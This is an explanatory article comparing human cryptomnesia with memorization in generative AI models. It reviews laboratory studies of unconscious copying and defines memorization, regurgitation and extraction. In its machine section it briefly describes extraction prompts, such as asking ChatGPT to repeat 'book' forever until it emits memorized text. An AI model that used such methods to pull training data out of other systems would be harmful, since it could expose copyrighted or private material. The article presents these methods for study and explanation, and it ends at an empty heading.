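# Human Unconscious Copying as a Benchmark for Model Memorization

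## What unconscious copying and model memorization mean

Unconscious copying happens when a person reproduces earlier material while believing it is new or their own. Psychologists call it cryptomnesia or inadvertent plagiarism, and they have studied it in the laboratory since the late 1980s. Generative AI models, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, also sometimes reproduce passages or pictures from their training data almost unchanged. Critics and defenders of these models both compare them with people, which raises the question of whether a model that repeats its training data is doing anything worse than a person who repeats something without knowing it.

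Answering that requires a human baseline, the rate at which people produce the same kind of match on the same task, measured the same way. It also requires using terms carefully, because psychologists and computer scientists developed theirs separately and count different things.

### Copying without knowing it

Brown and Murphy, who published the first laboratory study of unconscious copying (cryptomnesia) in 1989, defined it broadly. Loterre, a scientific thesaurus, reprints their definition in its *cryptomnesia* entry. A person produces a word, an idea, a song or a solution to a problem and believes it is original, or at least original in the present context, when they or someone else produced it before. A novelist who reuses a plot twist from one of their own earlier books and thinks it is new fits this definition. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (Gingerich and Sullivan,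 2013), a review of two decades of research, uses a narrower definition, in which a person claims someone else's idea and doesn't remember having encountered it before. The choice of definition affects the count, because repeating one's own earlier answer is an error only under the broad definition.

Either way, the person holds a false belief about an earlier item. Taylor (1965), in *Cryptomnesia and Plagiarism*, explained this belief by separating the memory of a thing from the memory of learning it. Someone who tells a piece of news to the person they first heard it from still knows that it is news, but has forgotten the occasion on which they heard it. Taylor called this partial cryptomnesia. In the full form, the content no longer feels like a memory, and the person experiences it as a new idea. Macrae, Bodenhausen and Calvini (1999), in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia*, describe the result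 as a mental illusion. A newer definition from Loterre classes it as a source misattribution error. This is consistent with the explanation Gingerich and Sullivan find most plausible, which is a failure of source monitoring, the judgements by which a person decides where a memory or idea came from.

According to Walsh's *From Mars to Oprah* (2013), the word cryptomnesia, literally "hidden memory", first appeared in an 1899 book by the Swiss psychologist Théodore Flournoy. The book was about Hélène Smith, a medium who reported past lives and journeys to Mars. Flournoy traced the accurate details in her reports to "the awakening and setting to work of forgotten memories" (quoted by the historian Alvarado). Psychologists and literary critics later narrowed the term to mean little besides accidental plagiarism.

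Deliberate plagiarism looks the same on the page as unconscious copying, but differs in what the copier knows. The dictionary definition that Walsh cites, taking someone's work and passing it off as one's own, implies intent. Intent is hard to prove in a real dispute, but experimenters can work around the problem. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, point out that participants keep claiming others' ideas even when they are told not to or rewarded for avoiding it. They also object to treating the error as a kind of theft, since their own participants more often made the opposite mistake of crediting a partner with their own ideas.

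Two people asked to name birds may both say "canary" by coincidence, without either drawing on a memory of the other's answer. A count of repeated answers therefore means little until it is compared with the number expected by chance. Brown and Murphy made that comparison on two tasks. In the recall-own task, people try to list the ideas they contributed earlier, and copying means listing someone else's. In the generate-new task, they try to produce ideas nobody has offered yet, and copying means repeating an old one. Hollins and colleagues note that copying exceeded chance on both tasks, and that many later experiments found the same.

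Unconscious copying is harder to separate from ordinary influence, and none of these definitions draws a sharp line between them. Everyone who writes a detective story has learned from other detective stories, but an unconscious copier reproduces something from a particular earlier work. Taylor reports a practical sign of this from Carl Jung, which is that the copier repeats the general course of a story and some unimportant details, but in different phrases. A writer who has only absorbed a genre has no reason to reproduce one book's unimportant details. Taylor thought that unintended word-for-word copying was rare, and suggested that it might happen to people with an excellent rote memory for words. Taylor examined two possible cases, one of which looked more like the careless filing of a copied poem than like cryptomnesia.

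### How a language model works

A large language model is a program that predicts text. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025), an essay by a computer scientist and a law professor, explains how this works for readers without a technical background.

The developers first gather an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, and break it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, made up of layers of connected nodes. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight or parameter, and a large model has billions of them. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. When the prediction is wrong, the training program adjusts the weights that contributed to the error. After a great many adjustments, the predictions reflect regularities in the text. For example, a model whose training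 data included fairy tales will give "time" a high probability after "once upon a", although nobody wrote a rule for it.

Generating an answer uses the same ability over and over. In the notation of Cooper and Grimmelmann, *V* is the vocabulary of tokens and θ stands for the weights. The model is then a function

*f*<sub>θ</sub> : *V*<sup>*j*</sup> → *P*(*V*)

which takes a sequence of *j* tokens and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model does not itself choose the next token. A separate sampling procedure does that, the program adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence, and the whole calculation runs again on the longer sequence. If the procedure always takes the most probable token, the same prompt gives the same answer each time. Most procedures leave something to chance. A passage from the training data may therefore turn up on one attempt and not on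 the next, with no change in the model.

A single weight in a model can contribute to the handling of many unrelated subjects, and training builds no index like the one a disk uses to locate each file. Nobody can therefore look up whether a given article is in the weights. In practice, researchers find out by prompting the model and comparing its output with the original.

Text that can be recovered from a model's weights may still never reach an ordinary user. Developers usually give a chatbot's model further training, which they call alignment, so that it follows instructions and keeps to their policies. They may also add filters that block certain requests or outputs.

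### Memorization, reconstruction, regurgitation and extraction

Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish four terms that people often use interchangeably. By their definition, a model has **memorized** a piece of training data when one can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Memorization is a property of the model, and it arises during training. In late 2023, a team led by Google DeepMind researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "book" forever. After a while ChatGPT stopped following the instruction, and it eventually produced a biography of the fantasy author Holly Black that was nearly identical to one on the web. The prompt had nothing to do with Black, but it revealed text that the model had memorized during training.

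**Reconstruction** means getting the copy out by any method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this with the papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius buried in the year 79. Nobody could unroll the scrolls without destroying them, but scholars recently used scans and machine learning to make out the letters that had been inside all along.

**Regurgitation** occurs when a model outputs a near-exact copy of training text, whatever the user intended. An example appears in the lawsuit that the *New York Times* filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The newspaper gave GPT-4 the opening of its investigation into New York's taxi trade, and the model continued with hundreds of words of the original. It made only small changes, such as writing "its yellow cabs" instead of "its signature yellow cabs" and omitting a few sentences.

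Regurgitation is also **extraction** when the user is trying to get the copy. Researchers trying to recover training images from the image generator Stable Diffusion entered the name "Ann Graham Lotz", and the program produced a slightly grainy version of a photograph of her from its training set. The *Times* did not discuss the purpose of its prompts in its complaint, so Cooper and Grimmelmann read the complaint as alleging regurgitation and leave open whether it also describes extraction.

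All extraction is regurgitation, and all regurgitation shows that the model has memorized something, but the reverse does not hold. For example, Google Books stores scans of whole books, shows searchers small snippets, and permanently withholds one complete page in ten. If that database were a model, the withheld pages would be memorized but never regurgitated.

Plenty of recognizable output fits none of the four terms. Cooper and Grimmelmann include pictures of Darth Vader after a bicycle accident in Telford, England, generated with DALL·E 3. The character is unmistakable, and the pictures may raise copyright questions, but the training data contained no such picture. The model combined things it had learned separately, which computer scientists call generalization.

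Another objection is that the copy comes from the prompt. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the *Times* lawsuit by saying that you could find the day's lead article in a toothpick, given an elaborate enough way of measuring and translating it. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the instructions would then have to contain the article. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening narration of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, it did so, but it did equally well with a parody about spices and a diner that they had just made up. Repeating the real narration therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT had memorized it. In the *Times* example, by contrast, the model supplied text that the prompt did not contain.

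Length matters because, as with the birds, a match can occur by chance. A model may well produce "I mean, it was dark, but" without having retained any particular page containing those words. Researchers commonly require a match of fifty tokens, about 25 words of English, before they rule out coincidence.

The human and machine terms do not correspond exactly, because unconscious copying depends on what the copier believes, whereas the terms for models depend only on what text or image someone can get out of the model. A person who recites a poem and names the poet has not copied unconsciously, but a model that prints the same poem on request, with the poet's name, has regurgitated it if the poem was in its training data. Jung's typical case of unconscious copying is a person who retells a forgotten story in new words. A model that did this would not count as having memorized the story, because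 the copy is not near-exact. Of the four machine terms, regurgitation is closest to unconscious copying, since both describe something produced and not just retained.

### What people use the comparison to claim

Defenders of generative models can use unconscious copying to argue that some copying is normal in any learner. People learn from other people's work and sometimes reproduce part of it without recognizing it, however hard they try not to. Models also learn from other people's work, so on this view an occasional copy is a by-product of learning and does not by itself show that the model is a copying machine.

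The claim is more often implied than stated. In a 2024 court filing that Cooper and Grimmelmann quote, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that its models pick up statistical correlations from text and create new outputs with a sophistication that "approximates human cognition". The filing describes the models as learning the way people do, a premise the claim depends on, but does not mention that people copy unconsciously. OpenAI responded differently to the *Times*, calling the newspaper's prompting "misuse" and not typical of what users do. Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that every large generative model memorizes some of its training data, and that memorizing differs only in degree from the rest of what a model learns. They also hold that a model is a copy, under copyright law, of whatever it has memorized, a point disputed in the courts.

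Critics claim that models copy more than people do, or copy differently. This need not contradict the defenders, because every learner might copy sometimes while one kind does it far more often. Whether models copy more is a question about rates that only measurement can settle, while the claim that they copy differently concerns how the copying happens and who can notice it. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) makes the second kind of claim about scientific writing. It uses "automated plagiarism" to mean misattribution that results from how a model generates text, regardless of any researcher's intent. A scientist who asks a model for help gets a passage with no source attached. Because the training data is hidden, the scientist cannot reliably tell a synthesis of many works from a paraphrase of one, and may publish the passage as new in good faith. The paper cites evidence that word-for-word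 text can be extracted from models, and extrapolates that they also reproduce ideas, proofs and research directions, rephrased and without credit.

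## Laboratory experiments on how often people copy without knowing it

We can't tell whether models copy more than people do without knowing how often people copy. This is hard to measure outside the laboratory because nobody has a full record of what a songwriter or novelist has heard and read. Brown and Murphy avoided this problem in 1989 by having participants produce the earlier material during the experiment, so the researchers knew exactly who had said what. Most later researchers have kept this procedure and changed the material, the delay or the instructions.

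### Brown and Murphy's procedure

The psychologist Ronald Kellogg summarized the procedure in a 1994 book on writing, quoted in The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014). Students in groups of four took turns naming members of a category, such as "parrot" and "canary" for birds.

Each student then did the recall-own task, for which Brown and Murphy required a full list. Hollins and colleagues explain that a student who had given four examples had to write down four, even if only two came to mind.

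The generate-new task came last and used the same categories. It requires a simpler judgement than recall-own because students only have to notice that "canary" has come up before and don't need to know who said it.

Kellogg reports that 75 percent of the participants listed at least one of someone else's examples in the recall-own task, and 70 percent repeated at least one old example in the generate-new task. Nearly all the copied examples came from other students, so it makes little difference here whether the definition of unconscious copying includes repeating oneself. Across three experiments, participants copied more when they wrote their answers than when they spoke them. Kellogg thought this hinted that writers may be especially prone to borrowing what they have heard in lectures and conversations, but did not know whether this extends to what they have read.

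Most summaries of the study give much lower figures than Kellogg's, usually between 3 and 9 percent, because they count answers instead of people. Elliman (2009), in the student research paper *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism*, gives 9 percent for the generate-new task, where copying was most common. Participants also copied more than chance would predict at all three stages, according to Elliman, including the first, when they were still taking turns. Hollins and colleagues confirm that Brown and Murphy counted copies as a share of each participant's output, so the 9 percent means that about one in eleven supposedly new examples had already come up.

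When each person gives many answers, most people can copy at least once even if few of the answers are copies. For example, if someone gives sixteen answers and each has a 9 percent chance of being a copy, the probability of at least one copy is 1 − 0.91<sup>16</sup>, or about 78 percent. A report on such an experiment could accurately say either that most people copied or that people copied less than a tenth of the time.

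### The rate expected by chance

Coincidental repeats are common with categories, because people tend to start with the typical members, and so did the group before them. Suppose that, when asked for a four-footed animal, 40 percent of people say "dog" first, 30 percent "cat", 20 percent "horse" and 10 percent "cow". Two strangers will then give the same first answer with probability

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

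A match rate of 30 percent would not be evidence of copying on this task, but 3 percent could be strong evidence on a task where people almost never think of the same thing independently.

Brown and Murphy estimated how often answers would match by chance by giving the test to people who had not attended a first session. They scored these people's answers as if they had attended one, so any match with an earlier answer had to be a coincidence (Lange and Hollins, 2017, *Simulating performance in unconscious plagiarism*). There were many such matches, but participants who had attended a first session produced even more, and that excess is the evidence that they were drawing on what they had heard.

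For the generate-new task this is a demanding comparison. Participants have been told not to repeat answers from the first session, so anyone with a perfect memory would repeat none of them and score well below chance. If participants still score above chance, hearing an answer made them more likely to give it. A score at or below chance would be harder to interpret, because participants might be avoiding most of the old answers while unknowingly repeating a few.

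### Word puzzles and longer delays

In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), Marsh and Bower replaced the categories with word-search puzzles and the other students with a computer. The participant and the computer took turns finding words in four puzzles. Participants then tried to recall the words they had found themselves, and to find new ones that neither side had found yet. They copied substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had. How much they copied also depended on the delay before the test and on how thoroughly they had processed the words. The puzzle version became common, and Landau and Marsh (1997), in *Monitoring Source in an Unconscious Plagiarism Paradigm*, describe its three tasks as the current laboratory method.

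It is unclear how much of the increase is due to memory. A grid of letters contains a fixed set of words, and anyone is likely to notice the easy ones, so coincidental repeats may be more common than with birds or sports. Marsh and Bower also required participants to fill in a complete list in the recall task, as Brown and Murphy had. The use of a computer does show that people copy even when there is no other person to take credit from.

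In 1991, two years before the puzzle experiments, Brown and Halliday used categories and tested people after a week. Hollins and colleagues cite that study and the puzzle experiments as grounds for expecting more errors after a longer delay. In their own experiments, participants worked in pairs, and each named eight members of each of eight categories, such as fruit, sports and kitchen utensils. Twenty came back alone after one day, and again after a week, to recall their own answers. They did half the categories each time, on a blank sheet, and could write as much or as little as they liked. Their partner's answers made up 5.7 percent of what they wrote after a day and 13.4 percent after a week. The share rose partly because people remembered fewer of their own answers, but the number of errors also went up.

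The same experiment can produce quite different percentages, depending on how copying is measured. Hollins and colleagues also looked at all the partner's answers that participants recalled, whether they were trying to recall their own answers or their partner's. Participants had claimed 9.0 percent of these as their own after a day and 24.3 percent after a week. The one-week rate is nearly twice as high as under the earlier measure, although the amount of copying is the same.

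### Practical problems and invented creatures

Listing kitchen utensils has little in common with writing a story or inventing something, so several researchers have used open-ended tasks that require people to come up with ideas.

*The inadvertent use of prior knowledge in a generative cognitive task* (Marsh, Ward and Landau, 1999) summarizes a 1997 study in which Marsh, Landau and Hicks asked small groups for ways to improve their university and to reduce traffic accidents. A week later the groups met again, and each member separately wrote four new ideas on each topic. They were told not to use anything from the week before, but about 20 percent of the ideas they wrote as new came from the first session.

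In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark (2012) had groups of four think up unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. Each person gave four ideas per object. A week later, each person had to write down sixteen new ideas. The 27 people who completed the experiment repeated an average of 2.9 old ideas, or 18 percent of the sixteen. In a second experiment, students suggested improvements to their course, the university's facilities, the city centre and student life. The 28 who finished this task repeated an average of 1.9 ideas, or 12 percent.

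These participants had more contact with the ideas than someone who hears a suggestion once, because straight after the first session the experimenters had them imagine a quarter of the ideas and write improvements to another half. In the first experiment, people most often repeated the ideas they had not gone over again, at 1.23 per person. Each of the other three quarters contributed between 0.38 and 0.73. An experiment in which people heard every idea only once might therefore have found more copying. Some of the repeats must be coincidences, though, because any group of students is likely to suggest more parking, whether or not another group already has.

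People also rely on general knowledge about animals when they invent new ones, though it would be strange to call this copying. Marsh and colleagues describe experiments from 1994 in which Ward asked people to draw creatures that live on a distant planet. Without seeing any examples, participants drew animals with two matching sides, sense organs and limbs, even when Ward asked for creatures beyond their wildest imagination.

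Researchers measure the effect of particular examples by comparing people who have seen them with people who haven't. Smith, Ward and Schumacher did this in three experiments in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* (1993). One group saw three examples before sketching new designs, and a control group saw none. Marsh, Landau and Hicks used the same approach in 1996, with three example creatures that all had four legs, antennae and a tail. People who had seen the creatures drew those features much more often than people who hadn't, despite instructions not to use any features of the examples. The control group is the chance baseline, since it shows how often people draw features such as tails without seeing the examples.

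In 1991, Jansson and Smith reported that engineering students who saw an example before designing a device, such as a spill-proof coffee mug, tended to include parts of the example, even parts that didn't work well. Shared flaws are good evidence of copying because a designer is less likely to arrive at a bad feature independently than at a sensible one.

### The rates by task, delay and denominator

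The drawing studies count features of a design, so their results can't be converted to a percentage of copied ideas. The table gives rates for the other tasks. "Answers" means the share of participants' written answers that were copied, and "people" means the share of participants who copied at least once.

| Study | Task | Delay | Share of | Copying rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Murphy | Generate-new, categories | Same session | Answers | 9% |
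| Brown and Murphy | Recall-own, categories | Same session | People | 75% |
| Brown and Murphy | Generate-new, categories | Same session | People | 70% |
| Hollins and colleagues | Recall-own, categories | 1 day | Answers | 5.7% |
| Hollins and colleagues | Recall-own, categories | 1 week | Answers | 13.4% |
| Marsh, Landau and Hicks | Generate-new, practical problems | 1 week | Answers | About 20% |
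| Perfect and Stark | Generate-new, uses for objects | 1 week | Answers | 18% |
| Perfect and Stark | Generate-new, student life | 1 week | Answers | 12% |

Before subtracting the chance rate, people copied about 9 percent of the time on generate-new tasks with categories and 12 to 20 percent of the time on those with open-ended problems. The open-ended experiments also had a week's delay, so their higher rates don't show that creative work leads to more copying. Hollins and colleagues found that on recall-own tasks, a week's delay alone can more than double the rate.

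### Whether the copying is unconscious

A participant who can't remember a fourth bird may write down a partner's "canary" just to fill the space. Another may not bother to check whether an idea is new. Both answers are scored as copying, but the first participant doesn't falsely believe the word is their own, and the second may not have thought about whose idea it was. Critics have argued that much laboratory copying is of this kind or is coincidence.

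The early recall tasks were especially open to this criticism because participants had to produce a full list. Hollins and colleagues credit Perfect and Stark (2008) with pointing out that this requirement leads to many low-confidence answers, and that people may give answers they know to be someone else's to comply. Even a hint about how many answers are expected may have an effect. In the first experiment by Hollins and colleagues, participants could leave blanks, but the sheet had six asterisks under each cue. Participants made a surprising number of errors after only three minutes of sudoku. The researchers suspected that the asterisks had encouraged guessing and switched to blank sheets for the later experiments, including the one with the 5.7 and 13.4 percent rates.

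The next experiment was designed to separate what people think of from what they claim as their own. Forty participants did a recall-own task on sheets with two columns, one for their own earlier answers and the other for anything else that came to mind, including their partner's answers and new ones. On average, they wrote down about 32 of their partner's answers and put most of them in the second column. The rest made up 5.2 percent of the answers in the first column after a day and 16.0 percent after a week, which is close to the earlier rates. Participants could easily put an answer they knew was their partner's in the second column, so it is unlikely that they were knowingly claiming it as their own.

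People could still have been guessing honestly. In the same experiment, they claimed to remember giving answers that nobody had given. These made up 2.7 percent of the first column after a day and 11.5 percent after a week. If people can sincerely "remember" saying a word that nobody said, they can also do so with a word that their partner happened to say. This would look like copying even though the partner's answer had not influenced them.

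Lange and Hollins tested this idea with a computer simulation based on their own experiment. Pairs of people had taken turns forming shapes, such as letters, with their bodies, and returned the next day to repeat either their own actions or their partner's. The researchers counted how often people had produced each action. Simulated participants, with no memory of the first day, then "recalled" actions by drawing them at random, with common actions more likely to come up. Over 500 runs, this guessing produced roughly as many source errors as the real participants had made, but it did not match the number of correct answers or new actions.

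Lange and Hollins then made each simulated participant's own actions more likely to come up, as if the participant partly remembered them. The simulation now matched the results of the recall-own task well, though it still had no memory of the partner's actions. The number of recall-own errors alone therefore can't show that people copied, because a person could make just as many by remembering some of their own answers and filling in the rest with typical ones. The simulation did much worse at matching the results of people trying to recall their partner's actions, even with further assumptions. Lange and Hollins concluded that participants do more than guess, and that they probably also use details of the memory, such as what they saw, to work out where an action came from.

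Tenpenny and colleagues (1998, *In Search of Inadvertent Plagiarism*) had participants read and produce real members of some categories and invented members of others. As Marsh and colleagues describe it, the participant and the experimenter took turns making up the invented words, for example for sports or four-legged animals in an extraterrestrial language. This made coincidence very unlikely, because two people will often both think of "dog" but will almost never make up the same nonsense word. Participants repeated old answers more often than chance would predict when the category members were real, but not when they were invented. They had still kept some trace of the invented words, since they later identified them more easily in a perception test. Tenpenny and colleagues suggested that people may rarely copy by accident when they are trying to make something truly original, rather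 than something that is only new in the session.

Marsh and colleagues responded with four experiments on 332 participants. They suspected that unrelated nonsense words gave people nothing to learn, so they made up words that followed a pattern. For example, the names for fruits all had one syllable and three letters and ended in *d*. Participants learned six words for a category and then had to invent more, without using any aspect of the ones they had seen. Their new words tended to follow the pattern anyway. This shows that examples people have only just seen can shape what they invent. But it doesn't overturn what Tenpenny and colleagues found, because reusing a word's length and final letter is closer to ordinary influence than to repeating a whole word.

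Experiments that treat some ideas differently from others provide better evidence against coincidence. Perfect and Stark told participants not to guess in the recall-own task and to leave blanks when they couldn't remember. In the experiment with bricks and paper clips, people claimed as their own an average of 0.26 ideas that came from other members and that they had not gone over again. They claimed about 1.4 that they had improved for their own use, and about as many that they had improved for an older person. Coincidences should be about equally common in each group of ideas, so they can't explain a fivefold difference. The fact that improved ideas come to mind more easily doesn't fully explain it either, because imagining an idea helped people remember their own ideas just as much but did not reliably increase copying.

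Elliman describes a similar result on the generate-new task, from a 1999 study by Bink, Marsh, Hicks and Howard. Participants heard suggestions for reducing traffic accidents, supposedly made by either town planners or students. They later offered 13 percent of the planners' ideas as new, but only 8 percent of the students'. The researchers had swapped the labels between participants, so the two sets of ideas were equally easy to think of independently. At least the difference between the two rates must therefore come from what people had heard.

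Stark, Perfect and Newstead, in *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, used a creative task with a week's delay, and in one version offered money to participants who avoided copying. According to Elliman, 75 percent still copied at least once in the recall-own task and 92 percent in the generate-new task, and nobody earned the reward. This suggests that participants didn't know they were copying, since the money gave them a reason to leave out any idea they recognized as old.

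Confidence ratings give weaker evidence that older adults' extra copying is not just guessing. Older adults copy more than young adults on both tasks, but in the generate-new task they are no less confident about the answers they copy. If they were only guessing, one would expect them to be less sure.

Carelessness is harder to rule out than dishonesty as an explanation for the copying. After participants in experiments by Marsh, Landau and Hicks had written their new ideas, they saw a list of all the old ideas mixed with some new ones and had to say where each had come from. On this test the copying rate was in the low single digits or below 1 percent, compared with 20 percent when they were inventing ideas. Marsh and colleagues concluded that people had the information they needed to avoid copying but didn't use it.

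The two percentages have different denominators, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. The 20 percent is a share of the eight ideas each person wrote, or 1.6 ideas. The rate on the later test is a share of the old ideas on the list. With fifty of other people's ideas on the list, an error rate of 3 percent would also come to about 1.5 ideas. Another of their experiments gives the conclusion firmer support. In it, people copied less when the instructions told them to check carefully where their ideas came from, so at least some of the participants who had copied in good faith could apparently have caught the mistake by checking.

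## Laboratory experiments on why people mistake the source of an idea

If people can catch some of their copying by checking, we need to explain why they often don't check and why they sometimes check and still get it wrong. Gingerich and Sullivan favour source monitoring, which offers an answer to both questions. Psychologists have tested this explanation by changing one thing at a time, such as the delay before the test or what participants do with other people's ideas.

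### How people work out where an idea came from

According to the source monitoring framework (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993), a memory carries no label giving its origin, so people infer the origin from the memory's characteristics. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), a study of people writing with a chatbot, lists the main clues: sights and sounds, the time and place, feelings, and traces of the mental work that produced the idea. Someone who remembers a friend's voice suggesting a brick as a doorstop will credit the friend, while someone who remembers running through possible uses until "doorstop" came up will believe the idea was their own. When a memory has few such details, people rely on how familiar the idea feels or how easily it comes to mind, both poor guides to its source.

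People usually judge where an idea came from quickly and automatically. They can also check that judgement more slowly, by thinking about what the memory contains and whether their first impression makes sense. This takes effort, and Perfect and Stark note that people may skip it when the main task is demanding. Thinking of new ideas is demanding, and people have little reason to check an idea that already seems new.

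People may also take in very little about the source when they first see an idea. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) showed 101 German speakers 84 trivia statements on screenshots of six websites, three with content written by AI and three with content written by people. The researchers asked participants to imagine preparing for a pub quiz, which gave them a reason to learn the facts but not to notice where they came from. In a surprise test, participants recognized most of the statements, but the researchers estimate that they remembered the website for no more than 5 percent of those. When they had forgotten the website, they almost never remembered that its content was written by AI, and they remembered that it was written by people only 12 percent of the time.

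The framework predicts different errors on the two standard tasks. In the recall-own task, people have to decide who produced an idea. Remembering that they worked it out helps them decide, but familiarity doesn't, because their own ideas and other people's are both familiar. Anything that creates a similar memory for someone else's idea should therefore increase copying. In the generate-new task, people only need to recognize that an idea is old, and any memory of it is enough. Thinking more about an idea should therefore not increase copying on this task, and might reduce it.

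### Improving someone else's idea

Stark and colleagues tested this in 2005 by having participants imagine and rate a quarter of the ideas from the first session, write improvements to another quarter, and listen to another quarter again. Perfect and Stark ran many similar experiments over the following years and reported consistent results. Imagining ideas helped people remember their own ideas as much as improving them did, but only improving increased copying in the recall-own task. Improving an idea once could triple the copying rate, and in a 2008 experiment, improving ideas twice led to up to 13 times as many copied ideas. Neither activity increased copying in the generate-new task.

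In 2012, Perfect and Stark published two experiments, on uses for objects and on student life, that found a smaller effect. The table gives other people's ideas as a share of the old ideas that participants recalled as their own.

| What participants had done with the ideas | Uses for objects | Student life |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 15.6% | 26.8% |
| Imagined them | 15.6% | 21.7% |
| Improved them for their own use | 36.6% | 41.5% |
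| Improved them for an older person's use | 36.2% | 41.1% |

When the ideas were uses for objects, participants copied about five times as many after improving them. The share of ideas that were copied only a little more than doubled, because participants also remembered more of their own ideas after improving them.

Improving an idea also changes it, so people might claim improved ideas as their own because the ideas have become more personal or more detailed. Personal relevance seems an unlikely cause, because people claimed ideas they had adapted for an older person just as often as ideas they had adapted for themselves (last two rows of the table). To test the role of detail, Stark and Perfect ran an experiment in 2006 in which participants imagined ideas that someone else had already improved. These ideas were as detailed as the ones people usually improved themselves, but participants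 claimed them no more often than ideas they had not gone over. People therefore seem to claim an idea because they did the work of improving it, rather than because of how the idea changed.

Carelessness doesn't explain the effect either. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature*, a digest of research on plagiarism, summarizes a 2007 experiment in which Stark and Perfect replaced the recall-own task with a test that made participants judge the source of the ideas directly. Participants still claimed other people's ideas that they had improved, because they remembered working on those ideas and took that as a sign that the ideas were their own.

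People make a similar mistake about actions. *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* describes earlier experiments in which participants claimed to have performed actions they had only watched. The researchers who reported this suggested that watching an action produces an internal copy of the movement, which leaves a memory like that of performing it.

### Good ideas and expert sources

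In another 2008 experiment, Perfect and Stark told participants that judges had rated the group's ideas, though the ratings were arbitrary. Participants wrote no improvements to ideas labelled "excellent", one to each idea labelled "very good", three to each labelled "good", and none to those labelled "satisfactory". This design separated the effect of an idea's supposed quality from the effect of working on it. In the recall-own task, copying depended on the number of improvements and not on the rating. In the generate-new task, people were more likely to repeat ideas they believed were good, however many improvements they had written.

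In 2009, Perfect, Field and Jones found the same pattern with expertise. Each participant worked with a partner, secretly a member of the research team, who claimed to be an expert on either health or the environment. The partner offered the same ideas in both cases. Participants were more likely to repeat the supposed expert's ideas as new, but no more likely to recall them as their own. Improving ideas again had the reverse effect.

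The recall-own and generate-new tasks must measure at least partly different failures, because improvement affects only the recall-own task, while quality and expertise affect only the generate-new task. If a poor memory for other people's ideas caused both errors, anything that increased one should also increase the other. An average of the two rates would therefore not be a meaningful human copying rate. The generate-new rate is more relevant to writers, who are usually trying to produce something new, but a collaborator who has spent months revising a colleague's draft is in much the same position as someone in the recall-own task who has improved another person's idea.

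The reason people repeat experts' ideas more often is less clear. *The credibility of a source influences the rate of unconscious plagiarism* (Bink et al., 1999) reports three experiments, including the one in which people copied more ideas from traffic planners than from students. Two of them also tested participants' memory by asking them to recall the ideas and say where each had come from. Participants did equally well with both sources, so the difference in copying was not due to better memory for the planners' ideas or more confusion about their source. The planners' ideas may have come to mind more easily when people were looking for good solutions. In the third experiment, participants worked out the implications of each idea when they first encountered it, and the difference disappeared. People may normally give more thought to an expert's suggestions, and this exercise would have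 made them think about the students' ideas too.

Thinking more about an idea can also reduce copying in the generate-new task, as it seems to have done in the 2012 experiment on uses for objects. The experiment on student life showed a slight difference in the same direction, but it could easily have been due to chance. Perfect and Stark report the same tendency in their earlier studies, though it is not always statistically reliable.

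These results may not apply to music. *Source monitoring in musical tasks* (Rainsford, 2018) repeated the design with people composing melodies and found no evidence that improving a melody increased copying by itself. Encountering the melody again increased copying on both kinds of task, whatever participants did with it. Rainsford suggests this is because people learn music mostly through exposure, without deliberately memorizing it, so a familiar tune may not prompt them to think about its source. If so, a songwriter could copy a song just from hearing it often.

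### What comes to mind and what people reject

In recall tasks, people think of an answer and then decide whether it is the right kind. They can avoid errors by searching their memory narrowly so that few wrong answers come up (early selection), or by rejecting the wrong answers that do come up (late correction). Hollins and colleagues measured both with their two-column sheets, where people wrote down the answers they rejected as well as those they put forward.

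Early selection was weak. Participants thought of about 49 of their own answers when trying to recall their own, and about 41 of their own answers when trying to recall their partner's. They therefore relied mostly on late correction to avoid errors, and copying increased over time because they got worse at rejecting their partner's answers. In the recall-own task, participants thought of an average of 35 of their partner's answers after a day and claimed 2.75 of them as their own, or about 8 percent. After a week, they thought of only 28.6 but claimed 8.3, or 29 percent.

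The same study gives the strongest reason to doubt that people copy because they want the credit. When participants in the earlier experiment tried to recall their partner's answers a day later, 16.3 percent of what they wrote was their own. When they tried to recall their own answers, 5.7 percent was their partner's. After a week, the figures were 30.6 and 13.4 percent. The difference arises partly because people remember their own answers better, so they have more of them to put on the wrong list. When Hollins and colleagues calculated the share of each person's recalled answers that participants credited to the wrong person, they found no reliable difference between the two errors.

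However, when people wrongly remember an answer that nobody gave, they tend to credit it to their partner rather than themselves. After a day, such answers made up 15.6 percent of those that people credited to their partner but only 3.0 percent of those they claimed as their own. Psychologists call this the "it-had-to-be-you" effect, in which people who can't remember coming up with an idea tend to assume that someone else did. The 2009 experiment with the supposed expert suggests that improving an idea can overcome this bias. People gave away their own ideas more often than they claimed their partner's when they had not improved them, but claimed their partner's more often than they gave away their own when they had.

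Macrae and colleagues found that people copied more from a partner of the same sex, and more when they recalled ideas alone than when their partner was present. Distraction also affected how much they copied, as one would expect if checking an idea's source takes effort. *Social influences on unconscious plagiarism and anti-plagiarism* (2016) re-examined these effects. To study the partner's presence, it had participants write down everything that came to mind. The same number of ideas came to mind with the partner in the room, but participants were less willing to offer them as the ones they were trying to recall. The effects of the partner's sex and presence both disappeared when participants had to recall their own and their partner's ideas at the same time. Having to consider both sources seems to have the same effect as having the partner there.

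### Whether the strength of a memory is enough

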